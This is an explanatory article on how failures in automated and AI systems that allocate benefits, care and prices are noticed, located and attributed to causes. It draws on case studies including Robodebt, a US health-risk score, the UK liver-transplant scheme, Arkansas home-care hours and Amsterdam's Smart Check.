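# Diagnosing failures of AI systems that allocate resources and run economic and social institutions

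## What these systems do and what diagnosing a failure involves

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide, or help staff decide, who receives a benefit, which patient a clinic sees first, what a product costs and which claims an investigator opens. Some follow rules that a person wrote. Others, the kind most people now call artificial intelligence (AI), apply patterns that software extracted from past cases. Diagnosing a failure in one of these systems means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the part that caused it and understanding the problem well enough to fix it.

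A failure is an outcome that conflicts with the institution's own purpose or the law, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, and it may be in the data, a model, a rule, the connection between two systems or the way an organisation divides up its work. For example, a debt letter for the wrong amount is a failure, and the fault may be in the formula for the amount or in the income record used in the calculation.

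### From written rules to AI agents

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule. Australia's welfare agency used one from 2015 to 2019 to recover suspected overpayments, in the scheme now known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual employment income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported earning in that fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the agency asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the agency demanded back the part of the benefit that they would not have been entitled to at the inferred income.

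Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the twenty-six fortnights, so the rule wrongly infers hidden income in the thirteen fortnights on benefits. Anyone with the rule and the payslips can find this error by hand. Automation greatly increased the number of reviews. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, gives the department's estimate of about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with roughly 20,000 a year under the manual process.

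A statistical model instead estimates from past cases how likely something is, and staff use the estimates to rank, for example, patients by medical risk or claimants by risk of fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a British example. New claimants of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their costs until the first payment, and the model scores each request for risk before the department pays. The department paid 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model's direct effect has been small by comparison. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high-risk, saving less than £5 million.

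Pricing and trading algorithms act on a market rather than deciding individual cases. An online shop's program might check a rival's price every hour and set its own one per cent lower, down to a fixed minimum. A trading program sends an order to buy or sell when prices meet conditions its designers chose. The prices such a program reads next depend partly on how others reacted to its last action. The people affected receive no decision letter, so nobody is in an obvious position to appeal.

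The newest kind is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as databases and web forms. It is usually built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that the insurer uses in Australia to handle claims for food spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Three others check that the policy covers the loss, that there was a storm and that nothing suggests fraud, and another calculates the payout. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary for a human, who decides on payment. The company says the whole run takes less than five minutes. Public offices have begun to use agents for more modest jobs. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025)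 describes one that searches a county's case records and fills in benefit application forms, which the caseworker reviews before submitting them.

### What a trained model is

Statistical models and language models are both trained models. A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. If x is what an agency knows about a case, y is what happened and w is the parameters, then f(x; w) is the function's prediction of y. To train the model, engineers collect past cases whose results they know, and a computer repeatedly adjusts w in small steps to make the total error between f(x; w) and y across those cases as small as possible. After many rounds, the engineers stop and keep the parameters. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text.

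People choose which past cases to train the model on, what result to predict and how high a score must be before staff look at a request, and they can write those choices down. But nobody writes a rule such as "refuse if the applicant has moved house twice this year". The step from a case to its score exists only as arithmetic on the model's parameters. A patient reader can follow that arithmetic when there are five parameters, and some institutions keep their models that small for this reason. A large language model has billions of parameters, each of which contributes to many unrelated answers, so nobody can find the reason for an answer by reading them one at a time.

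In their writing about the American civil service, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its benefits system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the system learned from past decisions, the claim probably means that training found parameters that reproduce most of those decisions. Reproducing most decisions doesn't guarantee that the system contains the rules, and it carries over any mistakes in them. Training also rewards accuracy across all cases combined, so a model can do well on average but badly on unusual claimants, with nothing in its output to show which cases it handled badly.

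### How far such systems are in use

The US federal government publishes an unusually detailed count of its AI uses because the law requires civilian agencies to list them every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, with the Department of Health and Human Services reporting the most, at 447. Reports disagree on the growth since 2024. Government Executive gives 105 per cent, from a 2024 count of 1,757. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which matches the 2024 count of roughly 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

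Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had started to report research uses it previously left out. The list also mixes plans, pilots, working systems and retired ones. The Brookings Institution found that, of the uses with a stated stage, nearly 60 per cent were still in pilot or earlier. But the total also leaves out uses at the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify ordinary commercial products on a form instead of listing each one, unless the use is "high-impact". The upward trend is probably real. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the federal audit office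 GAO, found that uses at eleven agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

The 445 high-impact uses matter most for diagnosis. Agencies must report how they tested each one, how they monitor it and how people can appeal, but the Brookings Institution found some of the required information missing for more than 85 per cent of those already in operation. The high-impact label covers only AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that this is hard to determine when software informs a human's decision. She would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test seems better for tracing a failure, because a risk score that a caseworker glances at can change the outcome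 without being the basis for it on paper.

Use elsewhere is patchier than the American total suggests. Britain's benefits department had deployed one machine-learning model by October 2025, with four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). For business, some of the most specific figures come from the companies themselves. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that it processed 49.7 per cent of its German pet-insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement, but this figure cannot be generalised to the insurance industry, let alone to business as a whole.

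### Noticing, locating, explaining

Diagnosis consists of three tasks, and an institution can succeed at one and then fail at the next. Suppose a man's disability benefit stops because the agency's computers have added another man's wages to his file. The two men share a name and a date of birth. The income rule worked as written, but the added wages put him over the limit.

Diagnosis starts with someone noticing the failure. The man sees that the money has stopped, but he may believe the letter and not realise that the decision was wrong. The agency's records show a case closed for excess income, which looks the same as a correct closure. Agencies also check for errors themselves. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that the British department checks a statistical sample of cases in five or six benefits each year, carries forward the old error rate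 for the benefits it skips, and assumes a rate for those it has never measured, typically borrowed from a similar benefit. Sampling can show that errors are common without identifying most of the people affected. If an agency samples only benefits in payment, it also misses anyone whose benefit has stopped.

The choice of comparison also matters. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Their randomised trial used real past claims to compare the model alone, officials using the model and officials working unaided, with quality reviewers judging the results. Questions drafted with the model were much better than those in the historical files, and the officials liked using it. But the unaided officials in the trial did just as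 well and worked just as fast. An agency that had compared the tool only with its old files would have judged it a success and had no reason to investigate further.

Now suppose the man complains, and a caseworker sees from his bank statements that he earned nothing. She deletes the wages, restarts the benefit and closes the complaint. In April the matching program runs again and puts the wages back. She had noticed the failure and corrected his record, but the fault was one step earlier, in the link between two databases.

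The Australian Ombudsman's office went wrong at the same point, with larger consequences. It investigated after receiving 241 complaints about the averaged debts in three months. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, and traced most of the trouble to unclear letters, a confusing website and poorly briefed staff. Yet the same report contained the parts of the right answer, since it recorded that the department had stopped getting wage evidence directly from employers and that averaging had overstated some people's debts. Averaging continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that aspects of it did not comply with social security law. In fairness to the investigators, the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled them.

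The last task is to explain the failure. Suppose an engineer traces the man's wages to the matching program. If the program joins records on name and date of birth, she can explain the error in one line, and she knows both what to change (require a tax number as well) and whom else to look for (everybody who shares a name and date of birth with someone else). If a trained model does the matching, she may learn only that it gave this pair of records a score of 0.93 and that the program accepts anything above 0.90. She can block this pair, or she could raise the threshold to 0.95 and lose an unknown number of correct matches. But unless she knows why the pair scored so high, she cannot say who else has a stranger's wages on file. The Brookings Institution similarly notes that administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's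 suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. The engineer needs to understand the model only well enough to predict which cases will go wrong and to choose a change that stops them.

### Cause and responsibility

Saying that the bad match caused the man's loss means that his benefit would have continued if the right wages had been on file. Engineers use the term "attribution" for assigning a failure in this way to a component, a step, an agent or a person. Whether anyone is to blame or must pay is a separate question, which depends on people's duties, what they knew and what someone can prove. The agency would ordinarily owe the man his missing money even if nobody found the bad match. The engineer who built the matching program may have caused the failure without doing anything wrong, if she worked carefully from a reasonable specification.

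Robodebt shows that investigators can know exactly what was wrong with a calculation and still have very little to put before a court. By July 2023 a royal commission had established what was wrong with the averaging rule. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. One official had intentionally misled another department while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, which may have helped the scheme to last but cannot have caused the debts that people were already complaining about. Neither finding was for devising the rule. The Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It sent neither case to prosecutors because a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable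 doubt and could not hear key admissions that the two officials had made to the commission.

### What makes diagnosis harder

Four difficulties hinder diagnosis, and they grow as institutions hand more of their work to trained models. Opacity keeps the people concerned from knowing why a system produced a result, because a vendor keeps its workings secret, staff lack the training to follow them, or the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Feedback occurs when a system's decisions change the data that it or another system later uses, so an early mistake can produce data that seems to support it. Staff who no longer do the work by hand gradually lose their expertise, including the ability to recognise a wrong answer. When an institution has one AI system check another, as Allianz does with its audit agent, the checking system may miss the same errors or add its own. Researchers disagree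 about whether these difficulties could together leave failures across a whole economy undiagnosed.

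## How failures in public allocation systems came to light

An agency usually judges its system by figures that the system's decisions helped to produce. Those figures can look good while people lose money or care they are owed. The agency may never learn what happened to the people it turned away, or it may be testing the system against something other than what it cares about. In each of the five cases below, someone noticed the failure, though in some cases it took years.

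### People the agency turned away

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims, pays 7,000 and refuses 3,000. A year later its inspectors check the paid claims, find 350 that it should have refused, and report an error rate of 5 per cent. Suppose also that 600 of the refused claimants qualified. They have no payment to inspect, so the error rate doesn't include them. In total, the agency decided 9,050 of the 10,000 claims correctly, and it refused about one in twelve of the people who qualified.

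The agency doesn't know that it wrongly refused 600 claims. From its records, it can tell only that the number is between 0 and 3,000, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent. It can also lower its published error rate by refusing more people. If it refuses another 1,000 claims that it used to pay, 150 of them bad and 850 good, it will pay 6,000 claims, 200 of them in error. The published error rate will fall from 5 to 3.3 per cent, while wrongful refusals will rise from 600 to 1,450.

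When a decision determines which outcomes are recorded, researchers call the problem "selective labels". A label is the recorded outcome from which a model learns. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Lenders have the same problem, and testing credit models only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as foster care placement, are recorded only for families that staff chose to investigate.

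In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the system gives a person with characteristics x the score f(x) and accepts them if f(x) ≥ τ, the threshold. The outcome y is observed only for the people it accepts. Training the next model on those people alone is the "naive solution", because the engineers would be learning about the whole population only from people the last model accepted.

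A common repair is to give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail here, even when the record contains everything the officials saw. This could happen if officials refused every claimant of a certain kind, leaving no accepted claimant of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps, which seems reasonable where the experts were right but would also preserve their mistakes.

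Estimation is harder if the officials saw something that the record leaves out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range. Getting a single number requires assuming that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of case had a real chance of going either way.

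A benefits agency can estimate its wrongful refusals more easily than a court can estimate its wrongful detentions, because an official can still check whether a claimant qualified. If the agency reinvestigates 300 of its 3,000 refusals, chosen at random, and finds 60 of them wrong, it can estimate that about 600 were wrong in total. A court can't do the same, because nobody can establish what a detained defendant would have done if released.

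### A wrong target, accurately predicted

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of what the institution wants to know. Suppose a clinic wants to find the patients in greatest need and trains a model to predict next year's medical costs. Two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000. The other can't get time off work for appointments and will cost $7,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly will pass every test against the cost data, but it will rank the second patient well below the first.

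The model already predicts cost correctly, so more data would not help. The engineers compare its prediction, f(x), only with the cost, y, so they cannot notice the problem without a separate measure of need.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give sicker patients closer attention to try to prevent emergencies and save money. They choose the patients using commercial software that scores each person's risk, and in one widely used product the score was a prediction of cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, as saying that designers like cost because it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

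In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, so the score was not an accurate measure of need. The model predicted costs, and health systems spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

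The algorithm affected millions of patients before researchers found its fault. Patients probably could not have found it themselves, because those the programme passed over simply kept receiving ordinary care. The researchers needed the algorithm's scores and the race, costs and health of the same patients. An auditor with the complete code but no health records would probably have concluded, correctly, that the algorithm was a sound model of cost, and missed the fault.

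### Livers and the five-year window

In 2018, Britain began offering livers from deceased donors through a national scheme. Previously, the donor's region determined which transplant centre received the offer, and the centre chose among its own patients by need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes the two statistical models behind the scheme. One estimates how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other estimates survival after a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

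According to Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm worked against younger patients, whom one would expect it to favour because they have more years to gain. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an article in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about the limits of AI, quotes him as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Patient groups had already warned of the bias.

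A likely reason is that the score counts survival only over the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live four years without a transplant and forty with one, while a 60-year-old would live one year without and fifteen with. The younger patient would gain thirty-six years in total and the older one fourteen. If we stop counting at five years, the younger patient gains one year (5 − 4) and the older gains four (5 − 1), so the older patient gets the liver. The scheme was meant to maximise years of life gained, so survival within five years is a proxy target.

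Allen and colleagues had tested the method before its introduction by simulating whom it would have offered livers to and comparing deaths and years of life with the real record. Totals like these can improve while one age group does worse, so the test could succeed without revealing the problem. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients, but had also evened out death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. Somebody who cares most about preventing deaths on the list could reasonably call that a success. The algorithm also isn't the only cause of the age gap, because younger patients already waited longer before 2018, as agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting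 times* acknowledges.

The fault is harder to identify for cancer patients. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a short article in The Lancet, argued for more transparency, and the debate continued in the journal's correspondence that summer. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has examined how the scores would change if it updated the models' reference patients. The reference patient for cancer was a man who joined the list in 2009, and for everyone else a man who joined in 2006. The trends over later years were inconsistent within each group and between the two, which suggests that no single adjustment for the passage of time would correct the scores for both groups.

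The age problem took about five years to reach The Lancet and six to be the subject of a full study, but people needed very little access to see it. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, too many for most people to follow in their heads, but anyone who can calculate the score can change only the patient's age and see how the score changes. AI Snake Oil draws the lesson that people can understand how such a system behaves without understanding its internals.

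### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays aides to wash, dress and feed disabled and elderly people at home under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person got. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, called Resource Utilization Groups, which groups people by their answers to an assessment and sets the hours for each group.

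Recipients noticed as soon as their hours fell. One recipient was Ethel Jacobs, a bed-ridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The new method cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47 per cent of participants lost hours.

A cut does not by itself prove a fault, though. State officials said that the new assessment was more objective than the nurses, that they had expected changes, and that a substantial share of people had gained hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a news report on the website of IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan, also gives the recipients' answer, which was that they saw no evidence that the nurses had been biased and that the state couldn't produce figures on who had gained and who had lost. Without those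 figures, it was impossible to tell whether the formula was correcting old inconsistencies or introducing new mistakes.

The recipients' lawyers offered three times in writing to meet officials, who refused. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), the recipients' lead lawyer, Kevin De Liban, says that the people who chose the algorithm didn't understand it well enough to explain it. He was suing them and so was not a neutral source, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, also lists errors in the algorithm and outputs that varied wildly after small changes in the input. Such jumps are to be expected when an algorithm sorts people into groups, because one changed answer can move someone into a different group.

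A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had given recipients inadequate notice of the change. In May 2018, twenty-eight months after the state began using the algorithm, a state judge barred its use until the state had properly adopted rules for it. Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected. Both rulings were based on notice, so the courts could act without deciding how many hours someone like Jacobs needs.

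Stopping the formula did not restore nurses' authority to set hours of care. When the state asked whether nurses could set them again, a federal official replied that they could not use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal agency had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool.

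### Robodebt, which officials questioned before it began

Officials had doubts about Robodebt's averaging rule from the start. The welfare agency set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014, without mentioning possible legal obstacles. That November the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. During the planning, an official wrote in a draft email that the proposal had no support in current policy or law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* adds that someone later toned this down.

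The royal commission found, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts, that the proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The scheme started in July. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled the cases, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk, concerned that averaged income would produce debts where none existed. Her warnings had gone unheeded when she retired in 2017.

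By then people outside the agency had reached the same conclusion. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that the scheme had no lawful basis, in the first of five such decisions. The agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the rulings public, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government cited the commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases that went against averaging. He had a political interest in the number, but it agrees with Carney's estimate. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and calculates that about one in 2,000 reached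 an outside review.

The scheme ended in November 2019, more than four years after it started and five after the first legal advice. Carney points out that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady earnings, so the government had evidence of the fault throughout. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports the royal commission's view that officials deliberately withheld from the Ombudsman the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice. Those instructions would have shown that the advice covered essentially the scheme that later went ahead.

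### Amsterdam tests its own system

Amsterdam's "Smart Check" was meant to help staff decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city had good reason to be careful, since Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal. Smart Check dates from 2021, and its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists assessments of privacy, human rights and ethics.

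The city's tests showed bias, so it revised the model and tried it on real applications. Some bias remained, including against women, and the city gave up the project. The register lists September 2023 as the end date. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund's presentation of a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The journalists obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot through a public-records request. They confirmed the city's verdict that the system was neither fair nor effective.

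The likely fault is less clear than in the other cases. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary that should probably carry less weight than the investigation, describes an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 criteria. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each criterion, so staff can see how much each one raised the score. Amsterdam's model first singled out migrants and men too often. The engineers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more, and the model became biased against Dutch nationals and women instead.

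If the past cases were ones that staff had chosen to investigate, as is common in fraud detection, the engineers faced the selective-labels problem again. Reweighting changes how much each known case counts, but it doesn't provide labels for applications that nobody investigated. Whatever the exact cause, the city found the problem because it compared results by group on live applications while it could still abandon the system.

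### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | What they needed | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Outside researchers | In use on millions of patients before publication in 2019 | Scores, race, costs and health data for the same patients | Cost stood in for illness |
| UK liver score | Clinicians and patient groups | About five years to reach The Lancet, six to a full study of age | The scores of patients who differ in age | Survival counted over five years only; inconsistent estimates for cancer patients |
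| Arkansas home care | Recipients and their lawyers | Noticed at once; 28 months to the state court's ban | Hours before and after the change, and a lawsuit | Reported errors, unstable results and inadequate notice |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then a compliance officer, recipients and tribunal members | Questioned before launch; ran for over four years | The rule, fortnightly earnings and the legal advice | Yearly income spread evenly over fortnights, contrary to law |
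| Smart Check | The city itself | About two years, before full use | The model and results by group from a live pilot | Bias that moved when engineers revised the model |

### Do outsiders find most failures?

Three of the five cases roughly fit the impression, often given in writing about these systems, that only outsiders such as journalists, academics and lawyers find failures. This counts clinicians who use the liver scheme as outsiders. Amsterdam doesn't fit, and Robodebt fits only in that outsiders forced the government to stop. The government's own lawyers and at least one of its caseworkers had seen the problem well before any court did.

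Carney describes another case of a government finding its own mistake. Australia's employment department realised, very late, that its automated system for cancelling jobseekers' payments did not match the law, and it paused the cancellations. The tribunal had not detected this error. Outsiders also depend on what an institution discloses. When Amnesty International investigated Danish welfare algorithms, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality and withheld details of its contracts, according to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

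Still, I would not read much into a count of five, or of fifty, because institutions have little reason to publicise faults that they fix quietly. Suppose there are 100 failures. Staff find 60 and publish three of them, outsiders find ten and publish all ten, and nobody finds the other 30. Outsiders then account for ten of the thirteen published cases, even though staff found six times as many failures. In reality, outsiders could equally be finding more failures than staff, and we could not tell from the published cases.

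The cases support the claim that outside pressure matters most when the institution gains from the failure. Australia's Robodebt scheme was expected to save money, and officials had a budget target to meet. Amsterdam had much less to lose by abandoning an unfinished pilot.

### Is a readable rule easy to correct?

Robodebt's rule fits in a sentence and needed no engineer to explain it. This helped Carney show in an ordinary tribunal decision why the method was wrong, with no access to any software. Recipients had a harder time, despite the rule's simplicity, because the agency kept the details of the method secret.

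But explaining the fault did not correct it. The explanations stayed in draft emails and unpublished rulings, or with a caseworker whose managers didn't act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) addresses this problem in several recommendations, including that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that the departments have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to their most senior officials.

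Smart Check's engineers could see what each criterion contributed and wanted to fix the bias, but the revised model was unfair to other people. Being able to read a rule may not be enough to work out what a fair one would be. Arkansas also had problems with a simpler system. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by campaigners against the state's original algorithm, the system that replaced it declared 30 per cent of participants ineligible for any care. The state cut off many of them before they could appeal, although the campaigners had warned it more than twenty times that this was illegal.

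A government may also leave a well-understood fault in place because fixing it is expensive. Carney describes how Britain's Universal Credit pays people with irregular earnings very different amounts from month to month, because the system counts wages when they arrive rather than when the person earned them. The government kept the general design after adverse findings because it said rebuilding the system would be too expensive. Australia responded better to a comparable problem in 2024, when a tribunal panel found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. The arithmetic was no simpler than Robodebt's, but this time the ruling came from an authoritative panel and the royal commission was recent.

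The health-risk score, by contrast, came from a complicated commercial model, but the remedy, predicting illness instead of cost, was easy to state. On this evidence, faults are easier to find and prove in a readable system, but whether anyone corrects them depends more on who has the authority to act and what they would lose by acting.

### Failures missing from the sample

Somebody diagnosed the failure in all five cases. This is the selective labels problem on a larger scale, because we observe the cause of a failure only if someone noticed the failure, obtained the evidence and published it. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how many others there are or how long a typical one lasts.

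The failures we know about probably also over-represent cases in which many people lost something on the same day, and under-represent cases in which people were never offered something they should have been. Jacobs could compare the hours received before and after the change, and thousands of others had their hours cut at the same time. A first-time applicant whom a model wrongly rejects has no earlier figure to compare. The patients whom the health-risk score passed over may never have known that there was a score.

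Carney's figure of one in 2,000 is valuable because it has a denominator, which such figures almost never have. He calls it a world first. It exists only because the scheme collapsed, a class action established how many debts were false, and a royal commission then searched for the appeals. The agency had not marked its Robodebt cases, so staff had to read the tribunal files by hand, looking for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They couldn't do the same for the agency's internal reviews, and nobody knows how many people complained at that stage, lost and gave up.

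## Naming a cause when several parts contributed

Once someone has noticed a wrong decision and obtained the records behind it, they can look for the part that caused it. This is fairly easy when only one part was faulty, as with Robodebt's averaging rule. When several systems contributed, reasonable methods of identifying the cause can give different results, and the most common method may identify no cause at all.

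Suppose a benefits agency runs three automatic checks on every claimant. The first compares reported earnings with tax records, the second confirms identity, and the third uses a trained model to score the risk of fraud. Each check sometimes makes mistakes, so the agency stops a payment only if at least two of the three flag the claimant. One month all three wrongly flag a woman who is entitled to her benefit, and the agency stops her payment.

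### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury claims. Researchers who study AI agents use the same idea when they search a failed run for the "decisive error", a step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

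The test identifies no cause in the woman's case. Without the earnings flag, the identity and fraud flags would still have stopped her payment, and the same is true if either of the other flags is removed instead. Each of the three teams can truthfully tell an investigator that its own check made no difference, yet she would have been paid if no check had flagged her. If only the earnings and identity checks had flagged her, the test would have identified both flags as causes, because the agency needed both to stop the payment. So the test works when there are several causes, but not when there are more than the outcome required.

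The test also fails to identify a cause when that cause produces the outcome before another can, which philosophers call pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

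Something similar could happen at an agency where any one check can stop a payment. Suppose the fraud model gives a claimant a high score at midnight, and the earnings check stops the claimant's payment at 1 a.m. The agency's software would have stopped the payment at 2 a.m. because of the high score, but it skips payments that have already been stopped. The earnings check stopped this payment, but without that check the claimant would have lost it an hour later.

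### Halpern and Pearl's account

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition of "actual causation", meaning what caused a particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. An investigator first describes the situation with variables and equations. For the woman's case, let E, I and F equal 1 if the earnings, identity and fraud checks flag her, and 0 otherwise. The payment stops if E + I + F ≥ 2. The investigator can also use the equation to work out what would happen if a flag were changed by hand.

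An event then counts as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. Both the event and the outcome must have happened. The outcome must depend on the event in the but-for sense, either as things stood or after the investigator changes certain other facts. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a match can cause a forest fire but dropping a match and sneezing cannot. In the woman's case, if the investigator sets the identity flag to 0, the two remaining flags are only just enough to stop the payment. The payment then depends on the earnings flag, so that flag is a cause. The other two flags are causes by the same argument.

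If the investigator could change any fact, Billy's throw would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl deal with this by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. At the overnight agency, the matching variables record which stop orders the software sent. The fraud score could have stopped the payment only through an order at 2 a.m., and no such order went out, so the score was not a cause. If we hold fixed that no 2 a.m. order went out and remove the earnings flag, the payment continues, so the flag was a cause.

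Halpern concludes from cases of pre-emption that, to show that one thing rather than another was the cause, an investigator needs a fact that would have been different if the other had been the cause. In a shooting, that fact might be the side on which the bullet entered. A log of stop orders could show whether the earnings check or the fraud model was the cause, which a log of flags and scores could not.

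In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) disagree with the verdict on Suzy and Billy and hold both equally responsible. They compare them to two assassins who fire at the same person without knowing about each other. We would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first. This seems right about responsibility, and it also matters for repair, because if the fraud score was also wrong, the claimant would still lose her payment an hour later if only the earnings check were corrected.

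*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets investigators hold other facts at their actual values but not imagine different ones. The woman's identity check did flag her, so investigators can't suppose that it didn't when testing another flag. Under this version, no single flag caused the lost payment, but each is part of a cause, because any pair of flags counts as one. This is arguably the more useful answer for an agency, since it gives the smallest set of corrections that would have restored her payment.

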